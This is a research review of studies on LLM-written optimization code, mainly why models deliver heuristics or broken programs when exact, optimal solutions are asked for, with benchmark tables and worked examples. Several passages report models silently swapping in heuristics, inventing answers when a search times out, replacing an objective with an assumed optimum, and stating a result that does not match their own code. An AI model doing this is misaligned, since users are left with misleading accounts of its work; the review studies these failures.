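The second heuristic may have been better than the first, which would make it harder to recognize. For instance, a rule that also tries earlier boxes packs 6, 6, 4, 4 into two boxes. Sorting the items from heaviest to lightest beforehand usually helps further. But with items of 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, that improved rule puts the two 4s together and needs three boxes, although the items fit in two boxes of 4, 3 and 3.

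### The other tools

All the tools wrote similar heuristics for this problem in all three languages. The table gives the share of the 1,000 inputs on which each program found the minimum.

| Tool | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 75.4% | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| CodePal | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama3-70b | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 32.3% | 32.3% | did not compile |

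Every program for a given problem ran on the same random inputs. Eleven programs produced only three different scores, which suggests that the tools kept using the same few rules.

Catir and colleagues conclude that language models often implement popular heuristics rather than follow the prompt. Most of their evidence comes from the box problem. On many of the other advanced problems, programs failed because they ignored a constraint or implemented the right algorithm incorrectly. For example, in a problem about changing television channels, two programs scored 96.4% because they left out one rule. In a minimum spanning tree problem, all three of Llama's programs contained a function named after Prim's algorithm, an exact greedy method, but none solved any input.

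Copilot got perfect scores on the travelling salesman problem in Python and Java, but these scores don't establish that it wrote an exact method. For problems with many valid answers, the researchers checked such things as whether the path visits every place and stays within bounds.

CodePal relied mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and far stronger coding models have appeared since. The researchers say that they did not do extensive prompt engineering and that better prompts might have improved the results.

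### The board-cutting exercise

One exercise asks for the cheapest order in which to cut a board into smaller pieces. The teachers designed it for dynamic programming, but a greedy algorithm can also solve it. Of the twelve programs, only Copilot's Python version was correct, and it used a greedy algorithm. Almost all the tools attempted dynamic programming and got it wrong. One program did not compile, and the other ten each solved 0.1% of the inputs or none.

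In the usual version of this puzzle, each cut costs the length of the piece it divides, and the pieces may lie along the board in any order. The greedy rule works backwards from the finished pieces and repeatedly joins the two shortest. For pieces of length 2, 2, 3 and 3, it joins 2 and 2 at a cost of 4, then 3 and 3 at a cost of 6, then 4 and 6 at a cost of 10. The total of 20 is the minimum. In 1952, while working on data compression, Huffman proved that this rule always gives the optimum.

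The rule no longer finds the lowest total if the exercise requires the pieces to lie along the board in the order 3, 2, 2, 3. It can then join only neighbours, so it joins the 2s for 4, adds a 3 for 7 and adds the other 3 for 10, a total of 21. Cutting the board in the middle first costs 10, and each half then costs 5, for a total of 20. Dynamic programming finds this solution because it compares every possible first cut.

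The exercise had an exact greedy solution, so Copilot's greedy program was not a silent substitution of a heuristic for an exact algorithm. But if a user asks for dynamic programming because the problem has a condition that the greedy rule ignores, the same code is a heuristic.

### Greedy mistakes in programming contests

Contest problems often require a provably correct algorithm, and contest judges run the code on tests designed to expose incorrect solutions. Researchers have used these problems to classify language models' errors. The prompts in these studies don't ask for a particular exact method, so the results show how often models choose a wrong algorithm without such an instruction.

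Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 80 problems from nine regional contests held in 2024, after removing the most difficult problems and those that depended on images. The prompt told the model to act as a contestant and write a C++ program. The judges accepted 5 of the 80 programs. Of the rest, 63 gave wrong answers, 5 were too slow and 7 did not compile.

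Two experienced contest programmers then looked for the errors in the 75 failed programs. They corrected a faulty program until it passed, then put the suspected faults back one at a time to confirm which ones mattered. Choosing the wrong algorithm accounted for 12.4% of the errors they recorded. Wei and colleagues give a common example, the use of a greedy algorithm for a problem that needs dynamic programming or exhaustive search. Another 5.0% were mistakes within greedy algorithms, such as a local rule that leads to a valid but suboptimal answer. The two categories make up 17.4% of the errors, and an unknown share of these are greedy rules used in place of exact methods. These are percentages of errors, not programs, and one program can contain several errors.

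The researchers then tried to repair the failed programs, partly by telling the model what kind of error it had made. If the whole approach was wrong, they told it to start again with a different algorithm. If that didn't work, they gave it a new prompt with a structured description of the problem and ideas for an algorithm. The number of accepted programs rose from 5 to 46. DeepSeek-R1 could evidently write many of the correct programs with help, but the study doesn't separate out the cases where the original mistake was a greedy rule.

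A year later, Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 problems from the contest site Codeforces, 45 in each of seven categories. One prompt asked for Python code only. Another asked for a detailed plan and a mathematical proof before the code, which might be expected to discourage unproven shortcuts. With the second prompt, the share of problems Claude solved barely changed, from 62.2% to 63.5%, while GPT-4o's fell from 46.0% to 36.8%.

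Under the proof prompt, GPT-4o did worst on problems that Codeforces labels greedy, solving 28.9% of them, while Claude solved 64.4%. Jha and Jha report that GPT-4o often invented a provably wrong heuristic and then coded it. These problems do have a greedy solution, so its mistake was choosing the wrong greedy rule. On dynamic programming, GPT-4o solved 35.6% and Claude 60.0%, but Jha and Jha don't say how many of the failed programs used a greedy rule. The success rates may be too high, because the researchers ran each program on at most three public tests, which a wrong heuristic can easily pass.

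Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, separated the choice of algorithm from the writing of code. They gave 19 models 83 contest problems and ran the programs on the full official tests. In one condition the models received only the problem, and in another they also received an expert's explanation of a correct algorithm, which is much more help than an instruction to "use dynamic programming". GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, solved 67.5% of the problems without the explanation and 83.1% with it. The average across all models rose from 23.2% to 37.7%.

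Even with a correct algorithm in the prompt, GPT-5 failed on about one problem in six. Hadhoud and colleagues attribute such failures to faulty implementation. This is different from substituting a heuristic, though in both cases a user who requested an exact method doesn't get one. An expert also reviewed 22 solution plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for the study, and in 21 of them found no wrong or missing crucial detail in the model's understanding of the problem.

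### What the 2026 studies measured

There appears to be no published controlled test of this question on current models. Such a test would give a model the same optimization problems with and without a request for an exact method, repeat each prompt many times, and check whether the search in each program is complete.

Wang and colleagues tested the opposite instruction, a suggestion to use heuristics. The hand-written fallbacks in their early CP-SAT programs are more direct evidence, because the researchers had named an exact solver. The team banned such fallbacks before the main experiment, so its results don't show how often the fallbacks would otherwise appear.

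Another benchmark, *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), checks which algorithm the code uses. It alters known contest problems so that the original solution no longer works, in some cases turning a problem with a correct greedy solution into one that needs dynamic programming. Its checker runs each program and also examines its structure for signs of the required algorithm. In one altered problem, a knapsack whose items can't be split, the submitted programs passed all the functional tests but had no dynamic programming recurrence. They ranked items by value per unit of weight, the same greedy rule that misses the optimum in the three-item knapsack.

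None of the six prompting strategies in the study involves naming the required algorithm. The closest is a prompt that tells the model to work out how the required kind of algorithm has changed before it writes any code. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, this prompt produced the highest share of programs that were both correct and fast enough (72.5%) and the lowest share of wrong programs that reused the old solution (11.8%). Drawing a model's attention to the choice of algorithm therefore seems to help, at least for that model. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, were tested with only three prompts. When the prompt simply asked for code, their success rate was 33.3 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, about the same drop as for the older models.

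Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Opti-Agent-Bench*, study a related failure, where the description of the method doesn't match the code. They give AI agents industrial planning problems in business language and ask for a mathematical model, a program and a report. They check whether the program implements the mathematical model and whether the report describes the program accurately, and they list both kinds of mismatch among the main failures of current AI models. A mismatch could be a greedy loop in the program where the report describes integer programming, but it could also be a missing constraint.

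Current models sometimes write far more sophisticated code for these problems than Copilot's loop. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of efficient algorithms for large optimization problems, includes a bin-packing program by GPT-5.6 Sol that uses column generation. The program keeps a list of patterns, each of which is one way to fill a box. It solves a relaxed problem that allows fractions of patterns, uses the result to search for a new pattern that would lower the number of boxes, and repeats until it finds none. It then chooses whole patterns from the list.

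Even this program doesn't guarantee the optimum, because the best packing may need a pattern that isn't on the list. But if the search for patterns runs to completion, the relaxed problem gives a proven lower limit on the number of boxes. For the items 6, 6, 4 and 4 the limit is 2, so a packing with two boxes must be optimal. Copilot's loop doesn't produce a lower limit to check its packing against.

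The same benchmark contains a program by Qwen3-Coder-Plus, another coding model, that assigns road segments to vehicles greedily and never revises a decision. Neither example shows what a model does when a user insists on an exact method. The benchmark is about efficiency on very large problems, so it may reasonably accept heuristics.

Coding agents also often work from a context file of standing project instructions, where a user could write "always use an exact solver." *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) measured whether agents follow individual instructions of this kind, but it did not test instructions about algorithms. Compliance was strongly bimodal, with results clustered at two levels and few instructions in between. An average compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will use an exact solver when told to.

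### Reports from users

Individual accounts can show that something happens, but they can't show how often, because people tend to write about their more striking results.

In about April 2025, the Hacker News commenter adastra22 described a case in which a stricter request changed ChatGPT's approach. The user told ChatGPT to write a scheduling program for a space probe with many hard constraints, using the best tool for the job, and it wrote a simple Python program. When the user explained that the mission had only one chance and that the solution had to be correct and optimal, ideally with proofs, ChatGPT switched to MiniZinc, a language for describing problems to constraint solvers. The user thought the code looked correct at first glance but didn't report testing it. Schwartz also had language models write constraint-solver programs, to plan a personal schedule after pen and paper and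 a spreadsheet hadn't worked.

*On large language models and decision science* (Tafakkori, November 2025) includes full code and numbers from a test of ChatGPT 5. Tafakkori asked it how to choose items for a backpack with limited capacity, without naming a method. ChatGPT wrote a greedy routine for items that can be split and a dynamic program for whole items, and labelled each correctly. He then asked it to run the right routine on made-up data. For ten whole items and a capacity of 50, ChatGPT reported a "maximum total value" of 303.

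ChatGPT reported a total value of 303, but the dynamic program it had written is correct and would return 429, the value an exact solver later found. The greedy rule doesn't explain the error, since packing whole items by value per unit of weight gives 416 on this data. The items in ChatGPT's answer are worth 388 in total, so 303 doesn't match its own selection. The error arose between the code and the answer, so a user who checked only the code would have missed it.

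In a new chat, Tafakkori gave ChatGPT the same items and asked for a program that used FelooPy, a Python library for building optimization models. This time it wrote an exact integer program and didn't replace it with a heuristic. The program crashed because it passed a setting to the library incorrectly. After he fixed that, the solver returned 429 with the status "Optimal".

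## How often do generated solvers miss the optimum on a benchmark of 100 problems?

Tafakkori's test used one backpack problem, which is too few to measure how often generated code misses the optimum. Wang and colleagues used many problems and had a way to establish the optimum of each. When their prompt asked only for a correct solver, the three models' Python programs returned a feasible but suboptimal answer on about 1% to 3% of the test inputs. They returned answers that broke a constraint on 9% to 25% of the inputs, and they often ran out of time and returned nothing.

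### A hundred problems with known answers

The benchmark, CP-SynC-XL, extends an earlier one by two of the same researchers, Song and Cohen (2026). In *CP-SynC*, they gathered 100 problems from an existing test set and two public collections of constraint problems. Some are puzzles and others come from industry, such as sequencing cars on a production line. For 58 of them, any solution that satisfies the rules is correct. The other 42 ask for an optimum, so only those can have a suboptimal answer.

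Each problem comes with a reference model, a vetted statement of its variables, constraints and objective, which a solver uses to grade answers. The solver first sets the model's variables to the submitted answer and checks whether every constraint holds. For an optimization problem, it then searches for a solution with a better objective value. Suppose a program submits the 12-hour assignment of Ana, Ben and Cal. It satisfies every constraint, so the solver searches for an assignment under 12 hours, finds the 9-hour one, and grades the submission as suboptimal. If the program submits the 9-hour assignment, the search finds nothing better, which proves that the answer is optimal.

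Song and Cohen tested each problem on one instance (a set of input data), which the reference model had to solve within 30 seconds. Wang and colleagues added instances, often of increasing size, for a total of 4,577. They then dropped those that the reference solver could not solve within 256 seconds, leaving 2,565 (56%).

The filter makes the grading reliable, but it also removes the cases where a heuristic is easiest to justify. An exact solver with a good model can find the optimum for every remaining instance and prove it optimal in about four minutes or less. The results are therefore weak evidence about very large problems, where an exact search may not finish.

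### Three ways of writing the solver

Each of the three models (GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote solvers in three forms. The first was plain Python, in which the model had to write the search itself. The second was a Python program that defines the problem and calls CP-SAT to do the search. The third was a program in MiniZinc, the constraint language ChatGPT chose for the space-probe schedule, and CP-SAT did the search here too.

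The plain Python programs could use only Python's standard library, so the models had no solver to call. The programs' results show how well hand-written searches perform, but not how often a model would write one if a solver were available. The study also ran the models at the least random setting and followed one program per problem in each condition, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between attempts.

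The researchers' bans on pure-Python fallbacks and time limits in CP-SAT programs also affect the results. Without a time limit in the program, CP-SAT runs until it completes its proof or the experiment stops it at 256 seconds, in which case there is no answer to grade.

In ordinary use, where nobody forbids time limits, CP-SAT code from these models may therefore return unproven answers more often than the benchmark suggests.

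### Correct answers, returned answers and fidelity

The study uses three measures. "Provided" is the share of instances on which the program returned an answer in the required format within 256 seconds. "Correct" is the share on which that answer also passed the reference check, which for optimization problems means it was optimal. "Fidelity" is correct divided by provided, or the share of returned answers that were correct.

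GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python programs returned an answer on 78.1% of instances and a correct answer on 63.4%. Their fidelity, the share of returned answers that were correct, was 81.2%, so nearly one returned answer in five was wrong. The table lists these percentages as correct / provided / fidelity for the plain prompt and the efficiency prompt.

| Form | Prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
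|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | plain | 29.1 / 47.8 / 60.9 | 63.4 / 78.1 / 81.2 | 60.6 / 70.8 / 85.6 |
| Plain Python | efficiency | 29.5 / 56.8 / 51.9 | 63.0 / 78.1 / 80.7 | 64.0 / 76.1 / 84.1 |
| CP-SAT in Python | plain | 43.9 / 52.3 / 83.9 | 70.2 / 78.6 / 89.3 | 71.6 / 81.6 / 87.8 |
| CP-SAT in Python | efficiency | 36.5 / 53.8 / 67.8 | 71.1 / 80.2 / 88.7 | 72.2 / 81.4 / 88.7 |
| MiniZinc | plain | 30.0 / 33.8 / 88.8 | 52.2 / 56.5 / 92.4 | 54.4 / 58.8 / 92.5 |
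| MiniZinc | efficiency | 26.9 / 32.3 / 83.3 | 54.1 / 59.7 / 90.6 | 50.8 / 57.0 / 89.1 |

CP-SAT programs in Python gave the most correct answers for every model. MiniZinc programs used the same solver but answered far fewer instances, probably because the models write MiniZinc less fluently than Python. Song and Cohen tested five older models on MiniZinc and found that syntax errors were the most common fault. The answers that MiniZinc programs did return were more likely to be right. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the checks that MiniZinc runs on a program before the search starts, which catch some mistakes that a Python function would carry through to its answer.

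The fidelity figures don't measure how often a program used an exact method, because the checker grades only the answer. A greedy loop that happens to find the optimum counts as correct, so a count of suboptimal answers misses every silent substitution of a heuristic that still reached the optimal answer on the instances tested.

### Suboptimal answers and broken constraints

Wang and colleagues sort every run into five outcomes: a correct answer, a feasible but suboptimal answer, an answer that contradicts the reference model's constraints, any other rejected answer, and no answer. "No answer" was the most common failure in every condition. With plain Python and the plain prompt, it accounted for 22% of instances for GPT-5.3-Codex, 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Nearly all of these programs ran past 256 seconds, so they failed without misleading anyone about the quality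 of an answer.

The next table divides the wrong answers under the plain prompt by type. Each row covers the same 2,565 instances.

| Form | Model | Broke a constraint | Suboptimal | Other | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 631 | 87 | 21 | 739 |
| Plain Python | GPT-5.3-Codex | 311 | 55 | 11 | 377 |
| Plain Python | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 226 | 28 | 8 | 262 |
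| CP-SAT in Python | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 393 | 68 | 8 | 469 |
| CP-SAT in Python | GPT-5.3-Codex | 188 | 19 | 7 | 214 |
| CP-SAT in Python | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 256 | 0 | 0 | 256 |

The plain Python programs returned 170 suboptimal answers across the three models, or 3.4%, 2.1% and 1.1% of each model's instances, in the order of the table. More than four fifths of the wrong answers broke a constraint instead.

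These percentages understate the risk for someone who needs an optimum, because the 2,565 instances include some from problems with no objective. Optimization problems make up 42% of the problems. If they also made up 42% of the instances, the rates would be about 8%, 5% and 3%. These estimates are rough because the number of instances varies between problems and the 256-second filter may have removed more of one kind than the other.

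The suboptimal answers also came from only a handful of problems. The three models' Python programs gave 83 wrong answers to the most prominent of these, the ring-arrangement problem. If all 83 were suboptimal, they would make up nearly half of the 170 suboptimal answers, so a benchmark without that problem could have produced a rate about half as high.

Wang and colleagues' table lists 68 suboptimal answers from DeepSeek-V3.2's solver-backed programs, not far below the 87 from its plain Python programs. GPT-5.3-Codex's solver-backed programs gave 19, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's gave none. The study's text calls suboptimal answers "essentially absent" from solver-backed programs, which is true of Gemini and nearly true of GPT-5.3-Codex, but not of DeepSeek. An exact solver gives a suboptimal answer if the generated model of the problem excludes the true optimum or has the wrong objective. Since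 the programs were not allowed to stop the solver early, CP-SAT had presumably finished in most of DeepSeek's 68 cases and proved its answer optimal for the wrong model.

The DeepSeek-V3.2 counts are uncertain, however, because two sets of figures disagree. The provided and correct rates in the main results imply about 480 wrong answers from its plain Python programs and about 215 from its CP-SAT programs, but the breakdown by type gives 739 and 469. The two sets agree for the other two models.

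### Why so many answers broke a constraint

When a generated model omits a rule, as in the assignment that put Ben on job 3, the solver picks a forbidden solution whenever it has a better objective value than every allowed one, so the answer tends to break a constraint. Adding an unnecessary rule tends to make the solver return a suboptimal answer or no answer.

Under the plain prompt, the CP-SAT programs gave 837 answers that broke a constraint. Wang and colleagues examined the 750 from the twelve problems with the most such answers, and assigned each problem's failures to one or two of four causes, labeled M1 to M4.

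| Label | What the model did | Example | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Applied the template of a famous problem | Required the travelling purchaser to visit every town | 16% |
| M2 | Encoded most of a long list of rules and dropped one or two | Left out a rule when ordering pieces for a rehearsal | 38% |
| M3 | Returned the answer in a form that the checker reads differently | Used the wrong notation for an unmatched kidney donor | 36% |
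| M4 | Misread a special value in the input | Took a fuel cost of zero to mean that no route exists | 10% |

The third cause may make the programs look worse than they were. In the kidney-exchange problem, which involves arranging swaps among patient-donor pairs, all three models marked an unmatched pair by listing it as its own successor. That is a common convention, but the reference model rejects any pair that points to itself. This mismatch accounts for 108 of the 750 answers. Someone reading the list of swaps would probably have understood it, so some of the answers counted as breaking constraints were usable.

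Plain Python programs failed on many of the same problems, and they also contained errors in the search itself, which Wang and colleagues label M5. To estimate how common these errors were, they checked whether the same model's CP-SAT program also failed on each problem its Python program got wrong. If it did, they attributed the wrong answer to the translation of the problem, and otherwise to the search. By this estimate, search errors caused about 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong Python answers, 51% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 29% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The method is crude because a program can both misstate a problem and search it badly.

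Search errors took two forms. In 170 cases, the search stopped too early at a feasible but suboptimal solution. More often, the program ran out of its search budget and returned an invented answer, such as GPT-5.3-Codex's stacked squares or DeepSeek-V3.2's made-up knight's path. Five problems produced about 330 invented answers. On the square-packing problem, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 each gave 60 wrong answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave none because its programs were more likely to return nothing than to invent an answer.

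The suboptimal answers are the smaller group in this benchmark, but the harder one to detect, because they pass any check of the constraints.

### What the efficiency prompt added

The efficiency prompt barely changed the overall results of the two stronger models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No measure moved by more than 3.6 percentage points in any form of program, except that the share of instances answered by Gemini's plain Python programs rose by 5.3 points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, correct answers from CP-SAT programs fell by 7.4 points and fidelity fell by 16.1. The prompt mostly did not make programs faster. In plain Python and with CP-SAT, the typical program ran about as fast as before, and 40% to 63% of the instances that both versions solved took longer under the efficiency prompt.

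The average changes were small, but the changes on individual problems were large, so Wang and colleagues compared the code written under the two prompts and found six recurring changes, labelled A to F. The table gives the share of efficiency-prompt programs of the form named that showed each change. The last column gives the average difference in correct answers on the affected problems, in percentage points, for GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, in that order.

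| Label | Change in the code | Form | Share of programs | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A bound that nobody has proved | CP-SAT | 13.5% | +2.8 / +2.2 / −6.7 |
| B | An equivalent model that is harder to solve | CP-SAT | 4.0% | +15.0 / −7.8 / +2.9 |
| C | A solution worked out by hand and passed to the solver | CP-SAT | 19.5% | +0.9 / +1.8 / +6.1 |
| D | Silent loss of completeness | Plain Python | 16.2% | +1.8 / +5.5 / −3.7 |
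| E | An assumed optimum in place of the objective | MiniZinc | 0.7% | −33.4 / none found / none found |
| F | Many redundant constraints | MiniZinc | 29.1% | +1.3 / +0.9 / +0.2 |

The shares come from automatic searches of the source code, which are only approximate. For example, the search for unproven bounds flags any CP-SAT program with a comment containing a phrase such as "upper bound", whether or not the bound is correct. The searches also miss some faulty programs. In one count, 0% of GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python programs make random choices, yet the study reprints one that picks grid cells at random. The researchers treat the shares as lower limits on how often each kind of code appears. The shares aren't error rates, and they apply only to programs written under the efficiency prompt.

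The prompt asked for tight bounds based on valid reasoning, so a false bound violated the instructions. In the template-printing problem, GPT-5.3-Codex added a false cap, which corrupted a binary search. Instead of having CP-SAT minimize the number of pressings, the program repeatedly picked a total, checked whether any plan could meet it, and used the answer to halve the remaining range.

The same procedure might start with a range of 7 to 12 hours on the three-person assignment. Suppose the code also assumes, without proof, that Ben never needs to spend more than three hours on a job. He can then do only job 2, and the best total becomes 12 hours.

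| Question for the solver | Answer for the real problem | Answer with the cap on Ben | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 9 hours or less possible? | yes | no | 10 to 12 |
| Is 11 hours or less possible? | yes | no | 12 |

The program correctly proves two results about the wrong problem, then returns 12. Wang and colleagues found that most of GPT-5.3-Codex's bounds were true, even where the code gave no argument for them, while DeepSeek-V3.2's were more often false. This explains why the same change helped one model slightly and hurt the other.

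The most common change to CP-SAT programs was adding a hand-made solution. This did little on average, because most programs passed the solution to the solver only as a hint. The knight's tour, where the program forced the solver to follow its route, was an exception.

On the anti-magic square, a number-grid puzzle, GPT-5.3-Codex's correct answers fell from 83% to 9% when the prompt asked for speed. The plain version of the solver was already a heuristic for all but the smallest grids. The efficiency version aimed 85% of its moves at cells on lines with duplicate or extreme sums. Wang and colleagues think this focus led the search to a dead end faster and kept it there.

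Yet the table shows average gains for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro among programs that lost completeness. This is probably because a complete search written in Python often runs past 256 seconds and scores nothing, while an incomplete search sometimes finds the right answer in time. A benchmark that grades only answers rewards giving up completeness for speed, but a user who needs a proof of optimality gets only an answer that may be right.

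**An assumed optimum.** Programs that replaced the objective had the largest average loss in the table, 33.4 points, but there were only two of them. The bus-driver program lost 66.7 points, and the other program's results barely changed. The bus-driver case is still good evidence of silent substitution, because the MiniZinc version of the efficiency prompt did not mention heuristics. It told the model to prioritize efficiency as well as correctness, and suggested tighter bounds and extra constraints.

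The remaining two changes made solving slower but did not by themselves make the solver inexact. For a puzzle about connecting pairs of symbols with lines, GPT-5.3-Codex expanded a 40-line MiniZinc model to 156 lines to help the solver. On four of six instances, the resulting model was so large that CP-SAT couldn't load it within 256 seconds. Added constraints of this kind also produced some of the real speed gains in MiniZinc, but Wang and colleagues could not tell in advance which models would benefit.

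The efficiency prompt for the plain Python and CP-SAT programs invited heuristics, so the frequency of restarts and random moves can't show how often a model drops an exact method unprompted. The suboptimal answers under the plain prompt are better evidence, although a model limited to Python's standard library had to write some search of its own.

### Why four rounds of repair did not remove the errors

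The model had up to four attempts to repair each program. The framework first ran the program on a small instance to check that it finished and returned output in the right format, then on a harder instance with a 30-second limit. If either run failed, the model received the error message and its previous code, and tried again.

Neither run compared the answer with the reference solution. A greedy loop passes because it returns quickly and in the right format, so the model gets no feedback that better solutions exist. A CP-SAT program that leaves out one of the problem's rules also passes. The 30-second limit may even have favoured heuristics, since an exact search that needed 40 seconds had to be changed.

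The repair prompt also repeated the original instructions, so under the efficiency prompt, a model repairing a Python program was given the advice to use heuristics in every round. In the bus-driver problem, GPT-5.3-Codex's final revision contained the assumed optimum, so repair did not remove that error and may have introduced it.

Wang and colleagues compared the first working version of each program with the final one on about 4,500 instances. Under the plain prompt, repair raised the share of correct answers by 1.5 percentage points for Python and 3.5 for CP-SAT. Nearly all of the gain came from programs that had crashed or returned the wrong format. Under the efficiency prompt, repair lost 99 correct answers for the Python programs and gained 89. Repair did not make the programs faster.

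In earlier work, Song and Cohen found another obstacle, which they call refinement inertia. A model that has made a mistake tends to repeat it in later revisions. They allowed 64 language model calls per problem and compared two ways of using them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, repeated repair of one program levelled off at about 52% of problems solved, while starting a new program after every four failed repairs reached about 66%. The stronger Qwen3-Next gained much less from fresh starts. All the programs were in MiniZinc, so the results may not apply to hand-written Python searches.

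Asking an LLM to find its own mistakes is also unreliable. Song and Cohen had five LLMs review correct reference models, and the reviews wrongly reported a flaw in 28% to 73% of cases. An LLM that acts on such a review can break a correct program.

### Letting the model state the problem and the solver search

Wang and colleagues conclude that a language model should mainly write down the variables, constraints and objective and leave the search to an established solver, and that any search shortcut the model writes should be checked separately. They still allow the model to use the solver's own settings, for example to suggest which variables to decide first, because these change the order of the search but not the set of permitted solutions.

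GPT-5.3-Codex added such settings to 72% of its CP-SAT programs under the efficiency prompt, and results got noticeably worse on 8.5% of those problems. When DeepSeek-V3.2 used the same settings, results got worse on 35%. The settings can't make a valid answer invalid, so the difference probably comes from slower searches and other changes DeepSeek-V3.2 made in the same programs.

The results for correct answers strongly support the advice. Under the plain prompt, moving from plain Python to CP-SAT raised correct answers by 7 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The support from wrong answers is weaker. GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers fell from 377 to 214, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 262 to 256, and all 256 broke a constraint in the reference model. Letting CP-SAT do the search eliminated Gemini's suboptimal answers but not its misreadings of the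 problems.

These gains may differ in size for newer models, other solvers or longer attempts. The study tested a late-2025 snapshot of three models, with one solver, a medium reasoning setting and at most four repairs. Results already differed widely among the three. Under the plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plain Python programs gave more than twice as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V3.2's, and more than DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave even when they used CP-SAT.

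## Why does a model write a heuristic when the optimum was requested?

No published experiment appears to have isolated the cause. The main candidates are the conditions the model works under, the wording of the request, the way developers train models to write code, and the difficulty of writing an exact search. Paired experiments support some of these, while others are supported only by a reading of generated code or a plausible argument. Several could affect the same program.

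### Missing solvers and short deadlines

A program can call an exact solver only if the user's machine has one. Gurobi also needs a licence, and a model in a chat window usually can't see what the user has installed. A greedy loop in plain Python needs only Python, so it is the safer choice if the code has to work the first time.

That argument is conjecture when applied to everyday use. The closest evidence is the fallback loops that models added to their CP-SAT programs before Wang and colleagues banned such loops.

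Deadlines also favor heuristics, because an exact search that runs out of time may return nothing. In *Large Language Model for Discrete Optimization Problems*, Qian, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave language models bin-packing, crew-scheduling and vehicle-routing problems of widely varying size and allowed each generated program 300 seconds. They report that changing the numbers in a problem affected which method the models used, and that the models did not choose methods at random. Their four measures cover whether a program ran, whether it reached the reference value, how far its result was from that value and whether it finished in time. None of these identifies the method used, so the claim about method choice rests on the researchers' judgment.

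Human programmers often prefer heuristics too. *Fully Automated Generation of Combinatorial Optimisation Systems Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns a plain-language problem into an optimization program. The researchers restricted it to heuristics, explaining that these are generally simpler than effective exact methods and that most businesses would take a good answer on time over an optimal one that arrives too late. If much of the code that models learn from reflects the same preference, models would write heuristics by default. This is also conjecture, and it doesn't justify the substitution, since a user who asks for the optimum has already said that the usual preference doesn't apply.

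### How one extra line changes the algorithm

There is much better evidence that wording affects which algorithm a model writes. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) kept a programming task fixed and changed one line of context. The line might make execution speed the top priority, give the model the role of a computer science professor, or mention an irrelevant team name. They used 11 tasks, such as computing Fibonacci numbers or finding a shortest path, and 15 model configurations, with 46,535 runs in total. They tested each program and used a separate program to classify its algorithm from the structure of the code.

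For the five commercial models, the share of any one algorithm on a given task shifted by a median of 40 percentage points between cues in the same category. Cues that carried meaning, such as a role or a priority, moved the share by 67 points on average. Irrelevant details, such as team names and colour themes, moved it by 26 points on average, although their median effect was zero.

The results for shortest paths are the most relevant to optimization. Without a cue, 94% of the programs the researchers could classify used Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast exact method that requires all distances to be non-negative. With a cue that stressed correctness, 50% did, and the other half used Bellman–Ford, a slower exact method that also allows negative distances. Each figure comes from about 35 runs. At least on this task, stressing correctness moved the models toward the algorithm that is exact on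 more inputs.

Both algorithms return a shortest path on the study's inputs, and the alternatives in most of the other tasks also give identical outputs. The study therefore shows that cues can steer a model between correct methods, but not that they can make it give up the optimum. In its coin-change task, the usual goal is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, a greedy rule pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses one coin fewer. But the three algorithms that Narula and colleagues list for this task are all exact, and none is greedy. Coin change was also one of only two tasks in which no category of cue moved any algorithm's share by more than 45 points.

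Wang and colleagues' test of an efficiency prompt is the paired experiment that covers lost optimality. The prompt caused steep losses on a few problems and small average changes for the two stronger models.

Narula and colleagues found that when the prompt mentioned an import of `functools`, a Python module with a tool for storing earlier results, 83% of the Fibonacci programs stored results that way, compared with 17% without it. A project that already imports a solver might similarly steer a model toward using it, but nobody seems to have tested this. When Narula and colleagues repeated an identical prompt about five times at the least random setting, they got more than one kind of algorithm in about one case in six. A user who receives a heuristic might therefore get an exact method by trying the same prompt again.

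Naming an algorithm worked far better than hinting at it. The researchers asked three models for a specific algorithm in 120 runs, and the models complied in 118 under a lenient reading that accepted synonyms. This seems to conflict with Catir and colleagues' result, in which Copilot wrote another heuristic when told to use a complete algorithm. Copilot's age may explain part of the difference, but the requests also differed. Many algorithms are "complete", so the model still has to find one, whereas the 120 runs named short textbook routines.

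It is still unclear why cues have these effects. Narula and colleagues offer three hypotheses: a cue may lead the model to draw on code from a related field, a stated priority may influence each later choice, or the prompt's style may elicit algorithms that usually appear in that style. When they reworded the cues, meaning mattered more than capital letters or punctuation, which fits the first two hypotheses but doesn't distinguish between them.

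### Familiar problems in unfamiliar words

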